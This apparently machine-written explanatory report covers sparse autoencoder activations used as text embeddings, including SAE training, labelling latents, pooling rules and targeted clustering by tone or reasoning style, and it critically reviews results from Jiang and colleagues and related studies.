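# Sparse autoencoder activations as text embeddings for clustering and retrieval by chosen properties

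## What are dense embeddings and sparse autoencoders?

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text so that software can compare texts by doing arithmetic on their vectors. Semantic search, topic modelling and document classification all depend on embeddings. The common kind is the dense embedding, in which no single number has a meaning a person could read. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts a language model's internal numbers into a much longer list. Nearly every entry is zero, and many of the nonzero entries correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or a polite refusal. Since 2024, researchers have experimented with using these lists for search and sorting, because a user can keep the entries that concern one property and drop the rest.

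Suppose someone has 10,000 chatbot answers and wants to find the ones that hedge, meaning that they soften or qualify their claims. Searching for "perhaps" finds some of them but misses answers that hedge in other words. The same person might want to group the answers by how they reason, but a dense embedding will mostly group them by topic, such as taxes or recipes. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Dense embeddings grouped the solutions by whether the problem was about time and distance, money, or counting objects.

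### Dense embeddings and cosine similarity

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Its layers then update each vector using the tokens around it. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, and its numbers are called activations. A text of 300 tokens therefore has 300 hidden states at every layer.

To compare whole texts, an embedding model has to reduce each text's token vectors to one fixed-length vector. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual methods, which are averaging the token vectors or taking the highest value in each dimension. Other models keep only the hidden state of the last token, because in a model that reads left to right, only that state can draw on the whole text. The result is a dense embedding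 of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers.

The standard measure of likeness between two such vectors is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors dimension by dimension and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

The top line is a sum of products, but the individual products don't show which property made two texts alike, because the dimensions have no names. Applying the same rotation to every vector in a collection changes the coordinates but leaves every cosine the same. If a model is trained only through its similarity scores, nothing in that training pushes any one coordinate to match hedging or another recognisable property. A high score may come from shared meaning, looser relatedness, paraphrase, relevance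 to a query or overlap of words, and Opitz and colleagues point out that the score doesn't separate these.

Adeola (2026) measured one such mixture in *Focus On Facts*. In one test case, the original sentence is about charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface. A near-copy changes only "magnesium" to "beryllium", while a wordy rewrite keeps every fact. Over 8,327 such cases, a small embedding model gave the near-copies an average cosine of 0.99 with the original and the faithful rewrites 0.83. It ranked the near-copy, with its wrong fact, higher in 99.58% of cases. Length explains part of that, because the rewrites had about five times as many words as the originals. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrites added the least length, the near-copy scored 0.12 higher on average. The model has only 80 million parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models.

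Which properties of a text dominate the score depends on the model's training data. Developers typically train embedding models on pairs of texts that should match, such as a question and the passage that answers it, or two descriptions of the same event. In *Position*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that training on these pairs rewards models for matching topic and wording, and that a match rarely depends on a speaker's attitude or on what a sentence implies. In their pilot study on seven datasets of implied meaning, stance and social meaning, leading embedding models did only slightly better than a baseline based on which tokens occur.

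Results for style are similar. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 models on 96 datasets where style matters, with labels such as author or level of formality. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which ranks among the top five on the main general benchmark for embeddings, scored 2.67 out of 100 at clustering by these labels. The best model trained for style also scored low, at 25.92. Yet a simple classifier trained to read linguistic features from the Qwen vectors, sorting each feature into five equally common levels, was right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So the vectors contain at least some information about style, but the distances between them mostly reflect other things. A user who cares about style needs a way to extract that information, and a dense embedding has no labelled part that holds it.

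### How a sparse autoencoder works

The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for the unreadable dimensions. A network handles far more concepts than a hidden state has numbers, but any one text involves only a few of those concepts. The network can therefore store each concept as a direction spread over many numbers, with the directions overlapping. As a result, each number responds to several unrelated concepts.

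A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It takes a hidden state x, encodes it as a longer vector a, and decodes a into an approximation x̂ of the original:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each entry of a is the activation of one latent, the unit of a sparse autoencoder. W_enc has one row per latent, and the dot product of that row with x measures how far the hidden state points in a particular direction. The vector b_enc shifts the result up or down, which sets how large the dot product must be for the latent to activate. The function σ is often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. The approximation x̂ is the sum of the active latents' columns, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus the constant b_dec.

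The language model itself stays frozen. Training changes only the autoencoder, over a large store of saved hidden states, so as to make a quantity like this one small (the form is the one in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)):

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on those activations. The penalty also pushes all activations below their proper values. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the k largest activations and setting the others to zero, with k between 16 and 128. Later designs vary the rule, for instance by applying the limit across a whole batch of inputs.

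Limiting how many latents can be active at once makes them worth interpreting. A sparse autoencoder has more latents than its input x has numbers (two to nine times as many in the work of O'Neill and colleagues), so without a limit it could copy x. Two latents per input number, one for positive values and one for negative, would rebuild x perfectly but be no easier to interpret than x. When only a few latents can be active for each input, the autoencoder rebuilds its inputs better if each latent represents a pattern that recurs across many texts.

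A small example shows how a sparse autoencoder can work with more latents than the hidden state has dimensions. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and represents three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart: French at (1, 0), arithmetic at (−0.5, 0.87) and hedging at (−0.5, −0.87). The first number is −0.5 for both arithmetic and hedging, so it is not enough to distinguish them. Now take three latents, with these directions as the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder, and set the constants to zero. On a token that involves only arithmetic, the encoder computes −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state exactly. On a token that involves both French and arithmetic, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87), the activations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the rebuilt vector has the right direction but half the right length. The scheme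 works well when few concepts are present together and gets worse as the number increases.

The full set of latents is called a dictionary, and real dictionaries are far larger. Jiang and colleagues used one from the company Goodfire with a dictionary width, or number of latents, of 65,536. Goodfire trained it on the dense hidden states from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using a collection of chatbot conversations. Nick and Lily, the paper's two lead authors, reported in an earlier forum post that about 121 of the latents are active on an average token, or fewer than one in 500.

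The approximation x̂ never matches x perfectly, and no latent represents the part of x that x̂ misses. The latents also depend on the training data and on the dictionary width, since a wider dictionary tends to split broad concepts into narrower ones.

### How a latent gets its label

Training does not specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so its latents have index numbers but no descriptions. A person or program has to examine the inputs that activate each latent and describe what they have in common. *DECODE* (2026) gives the usual width as 16,384 to 262,144 latents, which is too many for people to describe by hand.

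Language models describe the latents instead. Most later work follows the method that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran the autoencoder over 10 million tokens of ordinary text and recorded where each latent fired. They then showed a language model 40 short passages per latent, with the firing tokens marked, and asked it to describe the pattern. To check the description, they gave it to a language model with new passages and asked which passages would make the latent fire. They put the cost of writing the descriptions at $200 per million latents, which works out to about $13 for a dictionary of 65,536.

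The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the strongest activations, the labels tended to be precise but miss weaker activations. Sampling evenly across all strengths sometimes produced labels too vague to be useful.

Jiang and colleagues give the labelling model ten texts on which the latent fires and ten on which it does not, and ask for the most specific property that the first ten have and the others lack. If the firing texts all mention dogs and the others do not, the label might be "mentions of dogs". They also tell the model to consider the words before each marked token, because a latent may fire at the end of a pattern that began earlier. For most of their experiments, they reused existing labels, which covered 61,521 of the latents, and they wrote new ones where precision mattered. Each label is in effect a guess from a couple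 of dozen examples, so separate tests are needed to measure how often labels are correct for other texts.

### Clustering, retrieval and a short history

The two uses of embeddings that matter most in this report are clustering and retrieval. Clustering divides a collection into groups of similar texts, without the groups being defined in advance. An algorithm compares the texts' vectors and groups together texts whose vectors are close.

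Retrieval ranks the texts in a collection by how well they fit a query. With dense embeddings, the software also embeds the query and sorts the texts by their cosine similarity to it.

Readable embeddings are older than neural networks. A bag-of-words vector has one dimension per vocabulary word, so anyone can see why two texts match, but it misses paraphrases that share no words. Dense embeddings can match such paraphrases, but their dimensions are not readable. In 2023 researchers began training sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of language models to understand the models.

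O'Neill and colleagues applied the technique to text embeddings in August 2024, training autoencoders on dense embeddings of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts. Many latents represented scientific topics, and some represented more abstract traits, such as humorous writing or criticism of a theory. Users could turn a latent up or down and decode the result back into an ordinary embedding to change what a search returned. But because these autoencoders start from one vector per abstract, they can only recover information that the embedding model kept.

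Jiang, Sun and their co-authors returned to the hidden states of individual tokens. They described the approach in the forum post in August 2025 and in a December 2025 paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They studied the texts rather than Llama, which served only as the reader model, processing the texts and supplying the hidden states. The reader model doesn't need to have written the texts, so one reader and one autoencoder can handle answers from any number of other chatbots. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since applied the same idea to the transcripts of AI agents, to track how their behaviour changes during training.

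In the forum post, Nick and Lily presented their work as an "alternative lens" on text, which they did not consider strictly better than a dense embedding. Working from tokens also creates a practical problem that the finished embeddings of 2024 did not have. A 300-token answer produces 300 separate lists of 65,536 activations, but software that clusters or ranks texts needs one vector per text.

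## How do activations on many tokens become one vector per text?

Jiang and colleagues keep each latent's highest activation across the text's tokens, a rule called max-pooling. The resulting vector, the SAE embedding, has one dimension per latent. It records which properties appeared in the text and how strongly, but not where or how often. Other pooling rules keep different information, and some researchers now average the hidden states before passing them to the autoencoder.

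### The pipeline

The software runs the text through Llama 3.3 70B, the reader model, and saves each token's hidden state at layer 50. Each hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a latent for repetitive text, for example, can't fire until the repetition has begun. Pooling over all tokens includes the latent's activation wherever it occurs in the text.

The encoder then turns each hidden state into 65,536 activations, and max-pooling reduces them to one value per latent:

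vᵢ = max(a₁ᵢ, a₂ᵢ, …, aₙᵢ)

Here aₜᵢ is the activation of latent i on token t, and n is the number of tokens. A 300-token answer has about 19.7 million activations before pooling. About 121 latents are active on an average token, so roughly 36,000 of those activations are above zero. The pooled vector has fewer nonzero entries than that, because many latents fire on more than one token.

The calculation doesn't use the latents' labels, and about 4,000 latents have none. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this is because Goodfire, the company that trained the autoencoder, removed many harmful features. Goodfire confirms on the model's download page that it removed "toxic features" before release. The dimensions most relevant to finding abusive answers may therefore be missing. Properties that rarely come up in chat may also have no latent of their own, because the training conversations came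 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a chatbot dataset.

Goodfire's online service accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, and Jiang and colleagues used only texts shorter than that. Anyone with longer documents would have to split them and decide how to combine the activations from each piece.

An optional last step replaces each activation with a 1 if the latent is present and a 0 if it is absent. Jiang and colleagues do this for clustering, comparing datasets and finding properties that occur together, but they keep the activation strengths for retrieval. When they compare datasets, they count a latent as present only if more than one token activates it, which removes some stray activations.

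They have also released the pipeline as a package, *InterpEmbed*. It saves the vectors as a table with one row per text and one column per latent, so the reader model has to process each text only once. The package can also mark the tokens on which a latent fired, so a user can check why a text has a high value for "hedging".

### Maximum, mean and count

Suppose a text has four tokens, "Perhaps the tax rises", and a toy autoencoder has five latents. The table shows invented activations for each token, then the results of three pooling rules. The count is the number of tokens on which a latent is active.

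| | Hedging | Tax | The word "the" | Increase | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perhaps | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| tax | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rises | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Maximum** | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Mean** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Count** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In such a short text, the rules give mostly similar results. If the text continues for another 396 tokens about tax, with no more hedging, the maximum for hedging is still 4, but the mean falls from 1 to 0.01. If the tax latent keeps firing at the same average strength, its mean stays at 2, which is 200 times as large. The cosine between two mean-pooled texts of this kind would depend almost entirely on their subject. In general, a latent that fires with strength c on m of n tokens has a maximum of c and a mean of cm/n.

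Max-pooling therefore suits properties that appear in a single sentence, such as a refusal or a disclaimer. It is less suited to matters of degree, because an answer with one "perhaps" can get the same value for hedging as an answer that qualifies every claim. Telling them apart requires the count or the mean. Max-pooling also doesn't show whether two properties are related in the text. If the latents for hedging and for drug doses are both present, the hedge may concern the dose or something else three paragraphs later.

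Length causes a further problem, because every extra token is another chance for a latent to fire. If a latent fires by accident with probability p on each token, and the tokens are independent, the chance that it fires somewhere in a text of n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001, this probability is about 10% for a text of 100 tokens, 26% for 300 tokens and 86% for 2,000 tokens. Real tokens aren't independent, so the true figures will differ, but longer texts will still tend to have more latents present. A clustering algorithm could therefore group answers by length when the user wanted to group them by tone. The mean doesn't have this bias, since extra tokens add to both the total and the number it is divided by. With max-pooling, it makes sense to compare texts of similar length or at least check whether the clusters differ in length.

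### What comparisons of pooling rules have found

The best pooling rule seems to depend on the task. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that summing activations worked slightly but consistently better than taking the maximum for ordinary document search. They argue that repeated weak activations are useful evidence, which taking the maximum discards. That is plausible for search by subject, because a document that mentions a topic repeatedly is probably about it. They also took the square root of each sum, which reduces the effect of repetition, and ranked the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that corrects for document length. Without such a correction, summing would favour long texts.

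For yes-or-no classification, exact activation strengths may not matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used latents from Google's Gemma 2 models to detect toxic comments, harmful prompts and attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens and recorded only whether the total passed a threshold. This did about as well as keeping the 20 or 50 strongest latents on each token, which was sometimes slightly better. They did not test taking each latent's maximum over tokens.

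*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measured how the latents of Gemma 3 27B respond when a text changes in language, script or wording. With max-pooling, the scores were all close to 1.0, and with the mean they varied erratically from layer to layer. Only the latents on the last token clearly separated the test conditions from their baselines, possibly because pooling over a whole text picks up so many common latents that different texts look alike. However, the last token's latents may not reflect a hedge in the opening sentence, so using them alone is a drawback when searching for hedging.

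Results for ordinary hidden states, without an autoencoder, are also mixed. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling rules for detecting environmental, social and governance content. The last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content. *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 pooling rules, including averages over names only and averages weighted by the model's attention.

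Some researchers join several vectors instead of choosing one. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes a system for clustering training examples that keeps the mean and maximum of each latent, separately for the problem and its solution, and adds statistics on text length. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses only max-pooling but applies it at four layers of the reader model and joins the results. Longer vectors keep more information but give the user more dimensions to sort through.

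*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of the advantages and disadvantages of taking the maximum. It compares two ways of scoring documents with a latent that responds to backtracking, where a writer abandons a plan and tries another. The first score is the latent's highest activation on any token. The second is its highest average activation in any 128-token chunk. Each score has a cutoff set so that at most 5% of ordinary documents would pass.

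When chunk averages replaced the token maximum, the latent's detection rate on real backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points. However, the share of passages it correctly rejected among those with cue words such as "wait" but no backtracking rose by 24 points. With a differently trained autoencoder, no result changed by more than five points.

None of these studies compares pooling rules for clustering by tone or reasoning style. Max-pooling is a reasonable default when the property may appear in only one sentence, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the best choice.

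### Training on tokens, chunks or finished embeddings

In all the methods so far, the autoencoder processes each token before pooling. Pooling first changes which properties the final vector captures. Suppose an autoencoder can keep only one latent active per input, and a text has four tokens. Each token scores 5 on a latent for its particular word and 2 on a latent for formal tone. When the autoencoder processes each token separately, the word latent always scores higher, so the tone latent never fires and no pooling rule can recover it. Averaging the four hidden states first lowers each word latent's score to 1.25, so the tone latent, which still scores 2, fires instead. The same averaging would lose a hedge that occurs on only one token, because its latent's score would also drop to 1.25.

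Wang and colleagues tested this approach in September 2026. They trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 21 of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B-Base, all on the same billion tokens of mixed text. Each had 65,536 latents, with at most 128 active per input on average. BatchTopK and Temporal worked on single tokens, and Temporal also had a training term that made neighbouring tokens activate similar latents. The other three worked on the average hidden state of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk was trained to reconstruct that average, Cross-Chunk to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, and Joint-Chunk to do both.

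Training on chunks produced more latents with an abstract meaning. For each autoencoder, a language model judged 1,000 randomly chosen latents from ten texts that strongly activated each one. It counted a latent as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording or formatting could explain. 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. Anyone selecting latents for tone or reasoning should therefore have more to choose from.

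The other results are harder to apply to SAE embeddings like those of Jiang and colleagues. One test was to find another chunk of the same document among 749 candidates, where the two chunks shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal, the better of the two token-level methods. But Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level latents for this test, so it doesn't show how max-pooling would have done. Two chunks of one document also tend to share a subject, which someone sorting by tone wants to ignore.

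The gap was largest for backtracking. After a language model rewrote the test passages without the usual cue words, the Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of them, while both token-level latents detected under 5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the token-level latents, because the rewriting also removed words that had activated them. Temporal detected the most on the original passages, averaged over five types of reasoning. Each method could also use only one latent per type of reasoning, whereas a user who filters an SAE embedding can keep hundreds. Still, the experiment shows that a single token-level latent with a label like "backtracking" may depend heavily on a few words.

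Chunk-level training can't show which token in a chunk caused an activation, and averaging can hide a property that appears only briefly. This loss is probably greatest with Cross-Chunk, since a remark that appears in only one passage does little to predict the next. A text with several chunks also needs pooling, and in the backtracking test Wang and colleagues took the maximum over chunks. They mention two related designs that follow natural units of text, one that averages over a conversation turn and another that works on single steps of reasoning.

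The remaining option is to train the autoencoder on dense embeddings of whole texts, as O'Neill and colleagues did with scientific abstracts. Each text then has only one input vector, so the latents need no pooling, and a company that has already embedded its documents doesn't have to run a large reader model over them again. But the autoencoder can't recover details lost in the embedding, such as a single hedged sentence, and its latents can't be traced to the words that activated them. Clavié and colleagues also note that in one earlier system, such latents did worse in search than the dense embeddings they came from.

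### How well dense embeddings predict the latents

To measure how much information SAE embeddings contain that dense embeddings lack, Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether each latent was present in a chatbot answer, given only the answer's dense embedding. They used 10,000 answers, 80% for training and the rest for testing, and left out latents that fired on fewer than ten test answers.

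Common latents are easier to predict than rare ones, both because guessing works better and because there are more examples to learn from. To correct for guessing, they used a normalised score:

(AP − f) / (1 − f)

Here f is the share of answers in which the latent is present. AP is average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks answers with the latent above answers without it. A random ranking has an AP of about f and so scores about 0, while a perfect ranking scores 1. If a latent is present in 10% of answers and the AP is 0.55, the score is 0.5. They also compared latents only with others of similar frequency, so that differences in the number of examples wouldn't distort the result.

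Even among similarly common latents, predictability varied widely. Of the latents present in about 6% to 9% of answers, the most predictable included those for religious ceremonies and mentions of silver, copper or bronze. The least predictable included those for command-line arguments and a chatbot's ability to communicate in a particular language. Of the latents present in about 13% to 18%, references to the chemical industry were easy to predict, while web addresses and knowledge cutoff dates were hard.

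Bad latents could also explain this pattern, since a latent that fires at random can't be predicted. To check, Jiang and colleagues wrote new labels for a sample of the most and least predictable latents and tested whether a language model could use each label to tell when the latent would fire. The model did about equally well on both groups, and with the label for web addresses it was right 97.5% of the time. So at least some of the unpredictable latents respond to something real that the classifiers couldn't detect in the dense embedding.

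Jiang and colleagues suggest that the properties hardest to predict from a dense embedding are often very generic, such as grammar, or so specific that a dense embedding blurs them while max-pooling preserves them. The examples fit this only loosely. Commercial activity is an ordinary topic but was among the hardest to predict, and hypothetical statements were among the easiest. So the test doesn't show that dense embeddings represent topic and SAE embeddings represent style.

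A low score also doesn't prove that the dense embedding lacks the information. A better classifier or more training data might recover it, since the rarest latents in the published examples appear in about 2% of answers, which leaves fewer than 200 positive examples for training. The test only predicts latents from dense embeddings, so it can't show what dense embeddings contain that the latents lack.

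A classifier's high score doesn't mean that a dense embedding will group texts by the property. The classifier may pick out a signal too weak to affect cosine similarity, as with the style labels that Rivera Soto and colleagues tested.

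## How can texts be clustered by tone or reasoning style instead of subject?

Targeted clustering groups texts using only the latents whose labels match a chosen property. For tone, these include latents for formality, sarcasm or hedging. Jiang and colleagues tried the method on synthetic news, maths solutions, film summaries and tweets. The method separated the news paragraphs along every property they tested and found plausible groups of maths solutions, but it failed on the tweets.

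### Choosing the latents

The user starts with a request in ordinary words, such as "I want to cluster these articles by sentiment", and turns it into a few keyphrases, which a language model can write. Jiang and colleagues told their model to give two to four phrases for a property with few possible values, such as sentiment, and up to ten for a broad one, such as topic. They also told it to include contrasting pairs like "positive" and "negative" and to avoid catch-all words like "style".

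Software then computes a dense embedding of each keyphrase and of every latent's label, and keeps the k latents whose labels are most similar to each phrase. The value of k was 100 for the news paragraphs and 500 for the maths solutions, which used only one phrase, "step by step reasoning". With two phrases and k = 100, the filter keeps at most 200 of the 61,521 labelled latents, or about 0.3%.

Dense embeddings mostly match texts by subject, but they can match a keyphrase to a label because the label's subject is the property itself. For example, a dense embedding can match the keyphrase "hedging" to the Goodfire dictionary's label "Polite hedging phrases used to soften or introduce statements", even if it would never group together the answers that hedge.

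The filter keeps exactly k latents per phrase, however many are relevant. If only 60 labels concern step-by-step reasoning, a k of 500 also keeps the 440 next-ranked latents, possibly including some for recipes, which are also written in steps. Some of the unwanted subject matter then returns. A small k may miss relevant latents. The user can read the labels and delete obvious mistakes, but that doesn't help with latents whose labels are missing or wrong.

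### Jaccard similarity

For clustering, only the presence or absence of each selected latent counts, so each text becomes a set of latents. Jaccard similarity compares two sets by dividing the number of latents they share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Latents missing from both texts don't affect the score. Any two texts lack most of the dictionary's latents, so counting shared absences would make almost all texts look alike.

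Suppose there are four chatbot answers: a formal and a casual one about tax, and a formal and a casual one about baking. Each has three latents for its subject and one for its tone. The two tax answers share three latents, and five different latents appear between them, so they score 3/5. The two formal answers share only the formality latent out of seven, so they score 1/7. Filtering to the tone latents leaves each answer with a single latent, which reverses the order:

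| Pair of answers | All latents | Tone latents only |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different tone | 3/5 | 0 |
| Same tone, different subject | 1/7 | 1 |
| Different subject and tone | 0 | 0 |

More generally, if each text has s subject latents and t tone latents, a same-subject pair scores s/(s + 2t) and a same-tone pair scores t/(t + 2s). Without a filter, same-tone pairs score higher only if the texts have more tone latents than subject latents.

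A text may have none of the selected latents. It then scores 0 with every text that has some, and its similarity to another empty text is undefined (0/0). The user has to set such texts aside or treat them as a separate group. Length also matters, because the score can't exceed the size of the smaller set of latents divided by the size of the larger. If a long answer has 80 of the selected latents and a short one has 20, they can score at most 0.25, even if the long answer has all 20 of the short one's latents.

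### Spectral clustering and cluster names

Spectral clustering divides the texts into a number of groups that the user chooses. It treats the collection as a network, where the link between each pair of texts is as strong as their similarity, and looks for a division that cuts mostly weak links. In the example with all latents, separating tax from baking cuts two links of strength 1/7 (about 0.29 in total), while separating formal from casual cuts two links of strength 3/5 (1.2 in total). The algorithm therefore divides the answers by subject. After filtering, separating the tones cuts no links.

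Checking every possible division would take far too long for a large collection, so the algorithm uses linear algebra to find a good one. In a standard version, Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of texts i and j, and dᵢ is the sum of row i of the table of similarities. The algorithm rescales each entry:

Mᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ / √(dᵢ dⱼ)

For c clusters, it then finds the c eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per text, that multiplying by M only scales. Strongly linked texts tend to get similar numbers. With all latents, the four answers have the same number in the first eigenvector. In the second, both tax answers have one number and both baking answers have its negative. The last step is to treat each text's c numbers as coordinates and group nearby texts with a simpler algorithm, usually k-means.

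The clustering algorithm requires a similarity score for every pair of texts, so 1,000 texts require 499,500 scores and 10,000 texts require about 50 million. It also returns as many groups as the user asks for, even when the texts don't naturally fall into that many.

To name a cluster, Jiang and colleagues compare how often each latent appears inside and outside it and take the five most over-represented inside. They add the five texts with the strongest links to the rest of the cluster. They then give a language model this material for all the clusters at once and instruct it to write a description of each that differs from the others, or "UNCLEAR" if a cluster has no evident theme.

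### Synthetic news and maths solutions

To create a test with known answers, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic (health, technology, sports or politics), sentiment (positive or negative), time focus (past, present or future) and style (factual or narrative). A good method should be able to group the same paragraphs by whichever of these properties is requested.

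The SAE embeddings separated the paragraphs well along each of the four axes, while dense and instruction-tuned embeddings mostly grouped them by topic regardless of the request. The experiment also worked with two autoencoders for a much smaller reader model from Google's Gemma family, though results varied by axis.

This shows that the filter can remove a dominant subject. But it is an easy case, because the language model wrote each paragraph to have a definite value on every axis and the number of clusters was known in advance. In a real collection, many texts are only slightly negative or partly narrative, and nobody knows how many kinds of tone there are.

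In the maths experiment, Jiang and colleagues divided the 1,000 school maths solutions from the GSM8K dataset into three clusters. There were no correct groups to compare with, so they had an LLM judge read the three cluster descriptions and assign each solution to one of them. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its members that the judge put back in it. Random assignment would give about 33%.

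| Embedding | What the cluster's solutions have in common | Judge accuracy | Conductance z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 500 latents | Transition words such as "First" and "Then" | 75.3% | −2.36 |
| SAE, 500 latents | Connectives such as "so" and "since" | 54.8% | −4.22 |
| SAE, 500 latents | Direct, sequential calculations | 73.1% | −4.26 |
| Dense | Time, distance and speed | 41.7% | −16.0 |
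| Dense | Costs, purchases and change | 93.8% | −45.9 |
| Dense | Counting objects | 98.1% | −22.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | Time and duration | 51.5% | −15.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | Financial problems | 97.8% | −40.1 |
| Instruction-tuned | Counting physical objects | 87.9% | −21.6 |

The instruction-tuned model was Instructor-Large, from 2022. Its instruction specified clustering by "step by step reasoning style", but the clusters were still about time, money and objects. Only the SAE embeddings grouped the solutions by how their authors wrote them.

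The SAE clusters were less accurate on average, with an unweighted mean over the three clusters of 67.7%, compared with 77.9% for the dense embeddings and 79.1% for the instruction-tuned ones. Part of the gap may arise because reasoning styles overlap more than subjects do. A problem about shopping is clearly about money, whereas a single solution can easily contain "first", "then" and "so". The measure also depends on the cluster descriptions, because a poor description lowers the accuracy of a good cluster.

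"Reasoning style" overstates the difference between these groups. Two of the three descriptions refer to particular connecting words, and nothing in them suggests that the solutions used different methods. A search for "first", "then", "so" and "since" might recover much of the same division, but the experiment compared the SAE embeddings only with other embeddings. Nick and Lily also report that using all the latents produces a similar grouping and that filtering improves it, so the filter was less necessary here than with the news paragraphs.

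### What the conductance z-score measures

The last column of the table shows how far each cluster would stand out to someone using dense embeddings. Conductance measures how strongly a cluster is linked to texts outside it. In its usual form, for a cluster that holds no more than half of the total similarity, it is

φ(C) = (similarity between members and non-members) / (total similarity of members to all other texts)

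A low conductance means that most of the similarity is inside the cluster. In the earlier example of the four chatbot answers, using similarities over all latents in place of dense similarities, the tax cluster has a conductance of 0.19 and the formal cluster has 0.81. The formal cluster therefore looks badly separated, even though its members share the tone the user asked about.

Jiang and colleagues compare each cluster's conductance in the dense embeddings with that of random sets of texts of the same size:

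z = (φ(C) − mean for random sets) / (standard deviation for random sets)

A random group should score around 0, and a more negative score means a tighter group. The dense clusters scored between −16.0 and −45.9, as expected, because the algorithm formed them from the same dense similarities that the score uses. The SAE clusters scored between −2.36 and −4.26, so they are only slightly tighter than random groups by this measure, and clustering the dense embeddings would be unlikely to produce them.

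That makes the SAE clusters different from the dense ones but not necessarily better, because meaningless clusters would also score close to 0. The z-score is only informative together with the judge's accuracy, which was well above chance for all three SAE clusters, so they are unlikely to be noise.

### Clustering with all the latents

Without a filter, the result depends on which properties vary most in the collection. Jiang and colleagues clustered short film summaries from the website IMDb into five groups. Dense embeddings gave familiar kinds of film, including war stories, romances and crime thrillers. The full SAE embeddings grouped the summaries by how they begin:

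- with "A" or "An"
- with a number, as in "Two newly paired cops"
- with the main character's name
- with the setting or period
- with the phrase "The story of"

These groups are easy to describe but probably of little use to anyone choosing a film. They arise because a latent for an indefinite article counts as much as a latent for war. The accuracies and z-scores published for these five clusters are identical to those for the five dense clusters, so one set was probably copied by mistake, and the numbers can't be used to compare the methods.

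The researchers then filtered the latents with the request "I want to cluster by how the characters are described". The new groups included heroes battling a powerful antagonist, an individual's journey into a mysterious situation, a group uniting for a common purpose, and an unlikely pair. A fifth group was about a specific event, organisation or period, which has little to do with character description. The top example for the battling heroes also fits poorly, since it mentions only Count Orlok's interest in a new house and an estate agent's wife. Instructor-Large, given a similar instruction, again produced groups close to genres, such as war, crime and romance. The filter changed the basis of the clusters, but the new groups were closer to types of plot than to ways of describing people.

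In more varied collections, even the full SAE embeddings group texts largely by subject or task. Jiang and colleagues made 50 clusters each from chatbot prompts, chatbot responses and the Pile, a large, varied text dataset. The SAE clusters included film recommendations based on video games, zoological species descriptions, and citations from federal appeals courts. A few grouped texts by form or language, such as repetitive or malformed lists, rhyming poetry and explanations in German. Users who want to cluster a collection like this by tone need the filter, because they can't rely on the full embedding to favour tone.

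The judge was about as accurate on SAE clusters as on dense clusters in these collections, though its accuracy generally varied more from cluster to cluster for the SAE. Among the published examples from chatbot prompts, the judge recovered every member of the SAE cluster on film recommendations but no members of the cluster described as simple "What is the capital of" questions. The judge had 50 descriptions to choose from, and some of them overlap. For example, another SAE cluster from the same collection was described as "Single-topic prompts", which could apply to almost any prompt.

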